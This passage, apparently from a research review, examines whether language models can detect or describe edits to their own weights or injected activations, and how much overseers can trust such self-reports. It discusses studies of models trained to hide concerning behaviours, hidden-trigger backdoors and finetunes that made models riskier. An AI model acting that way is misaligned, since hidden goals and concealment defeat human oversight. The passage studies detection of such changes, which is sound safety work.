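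The argument is weaker for larger changes. Thousands of edits will overlap with many more prompts, and an adapter trained on synthetic documents can act on every token, so the model would use altered weights to process even the general question. That could change its answer without making it correct.

An experiment could refute the argument by asking edited and unedited models both questions, with unrelated edits and unrelated questions as controls. A "yes" to the general question would have to become more likely after many different edits, and a "yes" to the question about Darrieux after an edit to her mother tongue in particular.

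Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether a model can tell that its weights have been edited. Gu, Huang and colleagues asked edited models about the facts, but not about whether the models had been changed. Among studies of synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues came closest. They asked models to name the false information they had recently learned, but the answers seemed to reflect which topic the models recalled most easily. The other relevant experiments change a model's activations while it runs, not its weights.

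### Asking models about injected thoughts

Lindsey tested whether models can detect a concept inserted into their activations. To get a vector for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He added the vector to one layer's activations, starting just before the question.

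A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect an injection, named the right concept, and made that claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition applies Lindsey's internality criterion. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest of the models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

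Lindsey also checked whether the injections made Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, and found no increase. But *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. The same model could still identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the injection was into early layers.

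In one failed trial, a model injected with the concept "ocean" said it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection affected its wording even though the model didn't report it. Random vectors were harder to detect than concepts, with 9 detections in 100 trials even at a greater strength.

The explanation in the prompt also mattered greatly. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. An overseer who suspects an edit could describe the possibility in the prompt, as Lindsey did, but a user who doesn't suspect one would have to rely on the model to mention it unprompted.

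### Noticing something without knowing what

An overseer would want to know which fact had changed, not just that something had. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that the models they tested could detect an injected concept without correctly naming it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and scored detection and naming separately. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but never named more than 13.9% correctly. Llama's best rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. These figures exclude incoherent answers. Neither model raised a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

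When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, but they should have resembled the right answer if the model could read the content of the injection.

Further experiments with Qwen suggest that the correct names mostly come from the injection pushing the model towards a word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at a later layer. Correct names also tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones. For injections at layer 35, correct names appeared after about 43 words on average, and wrong ones after about 12.

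Their controls also show that the detection claims are fragile. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it did distinguish the two, a strong injection led it to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so its responses still depended somewhat on the real question.

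An edited model would probably be even worse at naming what had changed. An injection of "bread" keeps pushing the model to write about bread, but the Darrieux edit pushes it towards "English" only when the text involves her. If the model were asked in general which of its facts someone had altered, it would have little evidence to use and might produce the equivalent of "apple".

### A default answer of "no"

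Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features respond weakly, each to different kinds of change. They suppress later-layer features that the researchers call gates. The gates promote "no" and are most active when there is no injection. If an injection suppresses them enough, the model can say "yes". When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

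Gemma's base model, which has had no training as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The researchers also compared successive versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The ability to distinguish the two cases appeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, but not after training on good responses alone.

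Models seem able to detect more than their default "no" suggests. Many learn during training to deny having thoughts or inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations on every trial. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, with no false alarms.

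Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it, so only the model's stored internal states could carry a trace of it. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers found a strong "yes" in layers near the end of the network, but the last few layers weakened it. After they added a document explaining how a model might introspect, the injection raised the probability of "yes" in the output from 0.8% to 39.9%.

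That document doesn't help every model. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the probability of a false alarm rose to 97%.

Given these results, a model's "no" is weak evidence that it has not been edited. The model may answer "no" by default even when its activations contain signs of a change. An overseer who can see the output probabilities can learn more by checking whether "yes" becomes more likely.

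### Does the model know what kind of change it was?

In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that they had finetuned its weights to favour a concept, and asked whether it detected the finetuning. In fact they had injected the concept into its activations, as before. With the explanatory document in the prompt, average accuracy on trials with and without an injection was 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one.

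So the model could report that its weights had been changed when they had not. It seems to have used the same signal to answer whichever question the researchers asked. An overseer who asked about edited weights and got a "yes" could not conclude that the model had distinguished an edit from some other disturbance.

The researchers also ran a small exploratory test that did involve different weights. A finetuned copy of the model, which had become broadly misaligned, processed the first part of the conversation, and the original model continued from the copy's stored states. The probability of "yes" to questions about introspection rose by only 0.8 percentage points on average. It rose by 11.9 points on ambiguous questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the researchers do not count the result as detection. Even a clear detection would have shown only that the original model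 could recognise another model's states as foreign, whereas an edited model has to judge states that its own weights produced.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell a change to their activations from an odd prompt. They added trials that left the activations alone but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the ordinary test, detecting a fair number of changes with few false alarms. But when the only options were an injected thought or nothing, they also labelled many of the odd prompts as injected thoughts.

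The researchers then gave the models a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result on the ordinary test but failed the one with three options. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the ordinary test may show only that a model can notice something irregular.

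Another of Lindsey's experiments partly supports the other side. He injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models he tested did both better than chance, so the injected concept did not simply replace the text. But he told the models which of the two to report, whereas Singh and colleagues required models to work out where an oddity came from.

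Detecting irregularity would still be useful to an overseer if edits looked irregular to the model. A false edit, though, may look odd just because of what it asserts. A model that still associates Darrieux with French could flag "English" as suspicious, but it might just as readily flag a surprising fact that was never edited, such as an actor's birthplace.

### What stricter controls leave standing

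*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) sets out three comparisons for checking whether a model's report of a change is genuine. The first is a sham trial, in which the researcher asks the same questions without altering anything. The second is a random disturbance, matched to the real one by its effect on the model's output rather than by its size, because a random disturbance of the same size can disrupt the output much less. The third is an observer, a separate copy of the model that sees only the visible text. Ferrara tested eight open models with up to 15 billion weights, altering their activations by methods such as scaling or adding noise.

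The models' reports were no better than guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, Ferrara measured an AUROC of about 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that an altered trial gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. Yet probes trained on the activations of two of the models identified altered trials with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A copy of one model that Ferrara finetuned for the task classified all 200 held-out trials correctly, so the test could detect correct reports.

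This is strong evidence that the models' stated answers contained no information about the changes, but weaker evidence about what they could report under other conditions. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer in every trial, which produces an AUROC of exactly 0.5 regardless of what the activations contain. The confidence it attached to that answer did vary, and separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. Requiring the models to reply only with structured data may also have hurt their performance. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B.

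Ferrara did not fully apply all the controls either. Matching by disruption worked for only one model, and the observer was the weakest of the three planned versions. These gaps would matter more if the models had succeeded, because they would have left other possible explanations for the success.

Finding a change with a probe is also less impressive than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one and asked which one had been altered. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They tested versions of the model saved at different points in its initial training, before any training as an assistant.

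| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could find the altered sentence long before the model could report it. It reached 37.2% even before training began, when all the weights were random. An untrained network has learned nothing, so the probe's success there shows only that a disturbance spreads through the network and leaves detectable traces.

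The same caution applies to the classifiers that recognise edited facts. However, the base model's 89.6% accuracy shows that a model can sometimes learn to report a disturbance without being trained for that task. Accuracy depends heavily on details such as the layer where the disturbance is injected. It fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected the same relative amount at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

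### From activations to weights

An injection temporarily changes the model's normal state, whereas an edit becomes part of that state. Lindsey's injections began partway through the prompt, so the model had earlier text processed without them to compare with. The Darrieux edit acts the same way every time her name appears, so the model has no unedited mention of her for comparison.

For a ROME edit, though, the two kinds of change can have almost the same effect. At Darrieux's key, the formula adds v − Wk to the output of one layer. If a researcher injected that vector into the unedited model whenever Darrieux's name appeared, the later layers would receive almost the same input as in the edited model, so the two models would give almost the same reports. The injection experiments are therefore relevant to edits when the question names the subject, but they offer no such support for the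 general question, where the edit adds almost nothing.

The later layers could in principle detect the added vector because they were trained with the old matrix. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT produce unusually strong signals, which might stand out as an injection does. Training on synthetic documents is probably harder to detect, because it can adjust the later layers while changing the fact.

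Even with ROME, the new value fits its context much better than "bread" fits a conversation about introspection, because "English" is a plausible answer to a question about someone's mother tongue. Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a fitting internal state can hide an intervention. He wrote "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and the model's next reply described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the reply described the word as intended. An edit may similarly supply the internal state that makes "English" look like the model's own answer.

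A good test on edited models could use the controls from this work. Following Singh and colleagues, it would compare an edited model with an unedited one whose prompt contains the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and ask each whether the claim came from an edit, the prompt or neither. Following Ferrara, it would include random changes to the same matrix that disrupt the output as much as the edit does. It should also record the probability of each answer, since a default "no" could hide a real difference.

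Researchers could run an easier experiment first. They would take a model that detects "bread" reasonably often, inject v − Wk at Darrieux's name, and ask the model about injected thoughts in the usual way. If it fails to detect this vector at strengths where it detects "bread", it would almost certainly fail to detect the edit too.

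## Can a model be trained to describe changes to its weights?

The experiments with injected concepts mostly tested models with no training for the task. A model might do better if researchers trained it on many examples to describe the traces of a change. Most studies of such training use changes in behaviour, and apparently only one has tested it on individual facts.

### What finetuned models report without this training

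Betley and colleagues (2025) found that finetuned models could sometimes describe a behaviour they had learned, although nobody had trained them to report it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller guaranteed rewards and another to write insecure code. The third experiment trained a model to get users to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying it itself. With very small adapters, the self-reports matched the training in 100% of answers about gambling, 85% of answers about code, and 66% and 56% of answers for two target words.

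However, the questions narrowed the possible answers. One was "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which allows only two answers, and another stated that the model's finetuning concerned choices between lotteries. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to the activations produced almost the same self-reports as the finetuning did. Such a vector might simply make words like "risk" more likely in any answer about choices. It would then cause both the behaviour and the report, without the model needing to represent the behaviour as its own.

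Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) note in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that models do much worse when the behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a rare phrase. The Darrieux edit is similarly hidden because it has almost no effect until her name appears.

### One adapter for many altered models

To teach models to report such changes, researchers use a recipe with four steps:

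1. They choose a base model M and a large number of changes, and write a short description of each one.
2. They finetune a separate copy of M to produce each change, without showing any copy its description.
3. They freeze the copies and train a single adapter, A. When they attach A to any of the copies, that copy should answer a question about its training with the right description.
4. They attach A to new altered copies that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

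The third step minimises this loss:

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | q, earlier tokens of yᵢ; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

Here n is the number of copies, Mᵢ is copy i, q is the question, and yᵢₜ is token t of the description of the change to copy i. Mᵢ ⊕ A is copy i with the adapter attached. The loss is small when every copy, with the adapter attached, assigns a high probability to the description of its own change.

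If every copy gets the same question and the same adapter, the copies differ only in their altered weights. So the adapter can do better than a good general guess only by making the answer depend on those weights. For edits like the one to Darrieux, researchers would make thousands of copies, each with one edited fact, and train the adapter until the Darrieux copy reported that her mother tongue had changed to English.

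### Hidden topics and news headlines

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained each copy to bring up one topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They made 4,760 copies, trained the adapter on all but 100, and asked the remaining 100, "What topic were you trained on?"

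For a second task, they trained each copy on 100 generated news stories that all expanded one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The copy never saw the headline, and the adapter had to make the copy produce it. Another model scored the answers on a five-point scale for similarity to the real headline. Each cell gives the average score for Qwen3-4B, then for Gemma3-4B.

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
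|---|---|---|
| Asking without an adapter | 1.21 / 1.12 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 / 4.82 | 1.25 / 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 / 1.16 | 4.22 / 4.56 |

Each adapter worked very well on its own task and was almost useless on the other. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to training examples that were too few and too similar. The adapters were more flexible within a task. For example, the topic adapter still scored above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the secret code as the trigger.

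The headline result shows that a model can learn to summarise knowledge it has absorbed, but that knowledge was unusually easy to bring out. The training had taught each copy to write about its event whenever someone asked for a short news story, whereas the same request would reveal nothing about the Darrieux edit. Goel and colleagues compared the adapter with several methods, including asking for a story and summarising it. That method did less well than the adapter, partly because the stories contained details that were not in the headline.

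Another of their experiments is more worrying for factual edits. They trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of 100 codes right in any of the five models. They suggest that a model can discover a hidden behaviour by partly carrying it out, whereas finding the trigger means working backwards from the behaviour to its cause. In the Darrieux edit, her name is the trigger and "English" is the behaviour. An adapter might therefore lead the model to mention English but not to say whose mother tongue had changed.

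### More behaviours and larger models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to more varied behaviours and larger models. One of their altered copies downplayed fire safety risks, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. After the usual training, they trained the adapter further to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

Larger models did much better. With an adapter, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights correctly described 37.7% of new behaviours of the kinds used in training, while the 14-billion-weight model correctly described 77.3%. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more kinds of behaviour also helped. The 14-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 20.5% with one kind to 64.4% with seven.

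A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as covertly promoting a country's interests, and have been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model using an auditing tool and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The gain is useful but modest, and these rates measure the agent's success rather than the accuracy of a single report.

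The adapter worked less well on changes that were already present when its training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours and found reporting rates of 22% and 26% in copies that acquired the behaviours after the adapter's training, but 8% and 10% when the base model had them throughout. An overseer who receives an already altered model, and has no clean version to train an adapter on, should expect the lower rates.

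False reports are a bigger problem. Shenoy and colleagues warn that their adapters often produce reports of made-up behaviours that resemble those in the training set. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a released adapter on eight finetuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each of 100 general questions five times and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the right behaviour. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switched entirely to French. For the second model, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour. Changing only the finetuning settings for the phrase-inserting model cut the adapter's success rate from nearly perfect to almost zero.

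Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each altered model, using that model's finetuning data. In one experiment, they saved the French-switching model at five points during its finetuning and trained an adapter for each. The success rate was at most 8% while the model had barely learned the behaviour, and rose above 50% once it had. The reports therefore tracked what the model had learned and did not merely repeat its finetuning data. But the researchers supplied much of what the model had to find, because their method computes a direction in the model's activations from the finetuning data and trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers.

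### Reading a new fact from a weight difference

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) ran the closest test on facts in *Imprint Reader*. (They are a different group from Chen, Wen and colleagues, who studied unlearning.) They reversed the usual arrangement by training one complete model, the Reader, and temporarily adding to it the weight difference from each altered copy of Qwen3-14B. The Reader also began as a copy of Qwen3-14B, so the weight differences corresponded to its own weights.

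Their facts came from questions in eight benchmarks, mostly scientific. For each fact, they wrote eight question-and-answer pairs and finetuned a copy of Qwen3-14B on them. They kept only facts that the original model got wrong and the altered copy got right, so a failed update can't explain a failed description. They trained the Reader on 8,592 such facts and the same number of behaviours, with this loss:

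L = −log P(k | m; θ_R + Δθ_k)

Here k is the description of the change, m is the question, θ_R is the Reader's weights, and Δθ_k is the frozen weight difference. Only θ_R changes during training.

The question m must not reveal the topic of the change. Chen, Lin and Shao write this condition as I(M; K) = 0, meaning that you can't infer anything about which change was added from which question was asked. A typical question asks the model to summarise the knowledge change it has just experienced. "Has anyone altered what you know about Darrieux?" would break this condition because it names the subject.

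A model with this training could learn to report a new fact or behaviour every time. To discourage that, a quarter of the training examples contained nothing to find. In half of these, the researchers added an empty update that left the Reader unchanged, and in the other half they added random noise. The correct response to both was to report no specific new fact or behaviour. The loss on these controls fell quickly, but Chen, Lin and Shao don't report how often the finished Reader still invents a new fact or behaviour. That rate would matter a great deal to an overseer, given the false reports from introspection adapters.

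They then tested the Reader on 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, and sampled 100 answers for each. At least one answer was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

### How lenient is a hundred tries?

An overseer who wants to know what changed can't use a method that gives 100 different answers without some way to pick out the right one. Chen, Lin and Shao could pick it out because they already knew the fact. A Reader that described a change correctly in 1 answer out of 100 on average would still have a 63% chance of passing this test. The Reader succeeded on 2 of 100 facts, which could mean that only 2 of its 10,000 answers were correct. With so few successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

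However, an answer passed only if it stated the whole fact, including the subject, relation, value and any necessary qualifications. An answer that said something had changed about Darrieux's mother tongue but named the wrong language would have failed, although an overseer could have used it to decide what to check. Goel and colleagues scored similarity on a scale, so their headline scores can't be compared directly with this 2%.

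A different measurement shows that the Reader extracts more information than its answers reveal. Chen, Lin and Shao measured the probability of each correct description with the matching weight difference in place, and again with one from another item of the same type. The matching difference raised the log-probability by an average of 0.1255 per token, which makes each token about 13% more likely and a 20-token description about 12 times more likely. But if the description's probability was originally one in a million, it would still be only about one in 80,000, and 100 samples would almost certainly miss it.

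This comparison shows that the Reader responds to more than the presence of an update. It doesn't show how well the Reader does on facts alone, because the average combines facts with behaviours, and the advantage could come mostly from the behaviours.

### Why are facts harder?

Behaviours may be easier to report than facts because they affect more of what a model writes. Chen, Lin and Shao taught each behaviour through eight varied situations in which the user's request never hinted at it. A model trained this way may well show the behaviour when answering a question about itself. There is no reason to expect a fact about one asteroid or one actress to influence that answer.

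The way the researchers taught the facts may also have made the subjects hard to recover. For factual updates, they trained the copy only on the words of the answers, not the questions. If a question named Darrieux and the answer was "English", the copy would have been trained to produce "English" after her name, but not to produce the name itself. A correct description needs both the name and the language. Some answers may have repeated the subject, and the researchers varied their wording, so this can be only part of the explanation. Training on the questions too would test it.

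The difficulty is similar to that of Goel and colleagues' adapter, which failed to find secret codes. The difficulty also fits the evidence that locate-then-edit methods change a fact in only one direction.

The Reader may also have learned a lot about the updates in its training set. By the end of training, its loss was lower on the training facts than on the controls, yet it described only 2 of the 100 new facts. Training on more facts might narrow the gap between training facts and new ones.

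Even a perfect score here would not show whether a model could report a knowledge edit, because these updates taught facts the model had not known, whereas the Darrieux edit replaces a fact it knew. A full report of that edit would include the original answer, French. No study has trained a model to report what an edit replaced, and apparently no one has tried this training method on ROME or AlphaEdit edits.

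### Changes that nobody planned

In all of these studies, the researchers chose a change, made it and then trained a model to name it. Real changes also have side effects, such as the London birthplace that appeared after an edit to Darrieux's mother tongue. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn to report side effects on safety.

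They collected 213 publicly available finetuned models, many made for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave each model and its original version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and measured how much finetuning had changed the model's willingness to comply. They then trained an adapter to make each model say whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a given category.

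They also designed an adapter that receives the original model's signal and the change due to finetuning as separate inputs, whereas a standard adapter does not receive the change separately. The table shows accuracy in the hardest test, in which neither the models nor the categories had appeared in training.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
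| Asking without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Adapter with separate inputs | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Untrained self-reports and those from the standard adapter were both worse than always giving the most common answer. The new adapter beat that baseline by about 8 points on Qwen and by less than 1 point on Gemma. Results were better for categories that had appeared in training, where the new adapter reached 72.6% on unfamiliar Qwen models. Both kinds of adapter also produced written descriptions that were much better than those the finetuned models gave unaided.

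These reports concern broad tendencies, so they provide little direct evidence about factual knowledge. They do suggest that a model can be trained to report more than the change someone deliberately made, provided that outside tests supply the correct answers for training. For factual edits, researchers could similarly measure which other facts each edit disturbed and train the model to report them.

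### Is the adapter an outside decoder?

An adapter might put into words the traces that weight changes leave in a model's activations without the model itself knowing about those changes. The adapter would then be working as an outside decoder, even though it is inside the model. Singh and colleagues raise a version of this objection to finetuning for introspection in general, which they say may install a mechanism for the task rather than reveal an ability the model already had.

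Systems other than the model itself can identify changes to its weights. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict what an adapter does using only the adapter's weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of other networks. It could detect hidden triggers of a kind absent from its training, but only in tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights. In Yoshida and colleagues' study, a probe on the models' internal states classified changes about as well as the adapters did, and sometimes better. A correct description therefore doesn't show that the model has special access to itself.

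The best reply to the objection is that a very small adapter can be enough. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced their adapter with a single vector, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, correct reports were 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. The same vector is added to every altered copy, so the model's existing layers must turn different changes into different descriptions. The smallest possible adapter on one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the training mostly draws out an ability the model already had, though they do not call it introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

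This reply works for behaviours but not yet for facts. Chen, Lin and Shao trained all of the Reader's 14 billion weights, which gave it ample capacity to learn a decoder, and they attached each change to the Reader rather than questioning the altered copy. Their result shows that a weight difference contains some readable information about what changed, but not that the altered model has access to that information.

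Another reply is that models have privileged access to their own computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what patterns in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B stood for. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 63.9 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. These scores don't clearly show an advantage for self-explanation, because two close relatives of the 8B model did as well as it did. The 70B model's score also rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate between its activations and those of the 8B model.

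Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with activations in its own format, while any other model needs them translated. Li, Guo and colleagues' results mostly fit that explanation. But even with the translation layer, a larger gap remained (49.7 against 33.8) when the models had to describe complete activations instead of single patterns, so either the translation was imperfect or the model has some further advantage.

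An adapter that works as a decoder could still succeed if the aim is only to produce reports that track edits. But the reports would come from the model and adapter together, and might disappear without the adapter. They would also need to be better than what an outsider could get from the same evidence. For a single ROME edit, the outsider's task is fairly easy if the original weights are available. The weight difference is Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so multiplying the row direction by C recovers the direction of the key k. The outsider could then run a list of names through the model and look for the one whose key points in that direction. In principle, this would identify Danielle Darrieux without using the model's reports.

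## How far can overseers rely on these reports?

An overseer usually wants to know whether a changed model has lost the knowledge someone tried to remove, learned a new or corrected fact, or been altered by someone else. The model can answer each of these questions, but the convenient answer to each is prone to a particular error.

| Question | Tempting report | Likely error | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
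| Has the knowledge gone? | "I don't know" | The model still has it | Forced choices, relearning speed |
| Has the fact taken hold? | "Yes, I'm sure" | The model drops the fact in other contexts | Practical tasks, questions that mention the old answer |
| Has someone else altered the model? | "No" | The model says "no" by default | Comparison with the original weights |

### Has the removed knowledge gone?

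An "I don't know" is weak evidence that a fact has been removed, since a model that refuses to answer can still pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. A correct answer is much more useful, because if nobody could have guessed the fact from the question, the removal has failed and the overseer needs no further test.

The outside checks can likewise prove that the model kept the knowledge but not that it lost it, because a check may miss knowledge that is there, as some of Kaleem's probes did. Relearning speed also needs a baseline, such as a copy of the model that never saw the material. An overseer without such a copy could teach the model some of the removed facts alongside invented facts of the same kind. If the model learns the removed facts much faster, it probably kept some knowledge of them.

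### Has the new fact taken hold?

If the model still gives the old answer, the edit has failed. Giving the new answer is weaker evidence that the edit worked, because an edited model can produce that answer and then reject it when the old one appears beside it. The overseer should therefore test the fact the way people will use it. If the model recommends oven settings, for example, the overseer should ask it for a recipe as well as asking about baking temperatures.

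A model's stated confidence is probably the least useful of its reports for telling whether its weights were edited, because unedited models also rate their own answers highly. Overseers should instead sample the model's answers to several wordings of the same question.

None of this shows that the fact is true, since an implanted falsehood can be just as firmly embedded in a model as a truth. When an edit is meant as a correction, the overseer still has to check the fact against an outside source.

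### Has someone else altered the model?

An overseer with a trusted copy of the original weights can detect any change by comparing that copy with the current weights, so the model's report isn't needed for that. The report could still help explain what the change did, which is hard to tell from the weights because ordinary finetuning can alter billions of them at once. But the one method tested on individual facts rarely described those facts correctly.

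Without the original model, an overseer can't compare weights or answers from before and after the edit. Classifiers that recognise edited facts are little help unless the overseer already suspects a particular fact. Overseers are most tempted to rely on the model's own reports in this situation, because they have little other evidence.

### What is one report of change worth?

Suppose that 5% of the models an overseer receives contain an unauthorised change, and that 33% of the altered models and 16% of the unaltered ones report a change when asked. These rates are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured them for edited weights.

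Out of 10,000 models, 500 are altered and 165 of those report a change. Of the 9,500 unaltered models, 1,520 report one too. The probability that a model reporting a change is really altered is

P(altered | report) = (0.05 × 0.33) / (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.16) ≈ 0.098

The report has raised the probability from 5% to about 10%. A denial does even less, lowering it from 5% to 4%.

False alarms limit the value of these reports more than missed alterations do. If twice as many altered models reported the change, a report would raise the probability that a model had been altered to only 18%. If the false-alarm rate fell from 16% to 3% instead, that probability would rise to 37%. A 3% rate is roughly the highest compatible with Lindsey's result of no false alarms in 100 trials. So when alterations are rare, most of a detector's reports of alteration could be wrong even if it raised no false alarms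 in a test of that size.

The wording of the prompt also affects the false-alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Both models did well when the prompt explained that the researchers might inject a thought, and even when it falsely said that injections were uncommon and told the model to be conservative. When the prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models raised more false alarms and detected fewer injections.

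The same report is more useful to an overseer who already has reason to suspect an alteration. If other evidence puts the probability of an alteration at 50%, the report raises it to 67%.

### Why ten answers are not ten pieces of evidence

Asking a model ten times would give an overseer much stronger evidence than asking once if the answers were independent. In the example, a report of change is about 2.06 times as likely from an altered model as from an unaltered one. Ten independent reports of change would multiply the odds by 2.06 ten times, raising the probability that the model was altered from 5% to nearly 99%.

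But all ten answers come from the same weights. An unaltered model that says "yes" because its training made it agreeable on these questions will probably say "yes" the next nine times too. In the extreme case, 33% of altered models and 16% of unaltered ones always say "yes", and the others never do. The probability is then 10% after one "yes" and still 10% after ten. Repeating the question shows how inclined the model is to say "yes", but not whether an alteration caused that inclination.

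Injection experiments show how strong the dependence can be. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* injected 500 concepts into Gemma and split them into two groups by how often the model noticed them. Gemma detected the 242 easier concepts 66.1% of the time and the 258 harder ones 8.8% of the time, for an overall rate of about 37%. If every answer were an independent draw at 37%, ten denials in a row after an injection would happen about 1% of the time. With the two groups' separate rates, the figure is about 20%. An overseer who relied on the first calculation would therefore be far too confident, after ten denials, that nothing had been injected.

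Some changes may never show up in the answers, however often the overseer asks. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had their model pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the prompt that worked best for this task, the answer read from a late layer was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and never right for "cats" or "bread".

Varying the prompt's wording helps with one source of shared error, because repeating a single prompt also repeats any mistake its wording causes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six background conditions. Accuracy was 42% with one combination and 84% with another, where guessing gives 50%. In one condition, the prompt included a poetic text about attention, and the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% when nothing had been injected. Injecting a concept made "yes" less likely.

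Rewording the questions doesn't remove a bias that affects all of a model's answers. To account for such a bias, the overseer needs to compare the suspect model with others that are known to be unaltered, preferably closely related ones. If the suspect model answers "yes" to ten varied questions and the related models answer "no", that is evidence that it differs from them, although an innocent difference in training could also explain the contrast.

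### Failure of access and failure of expression

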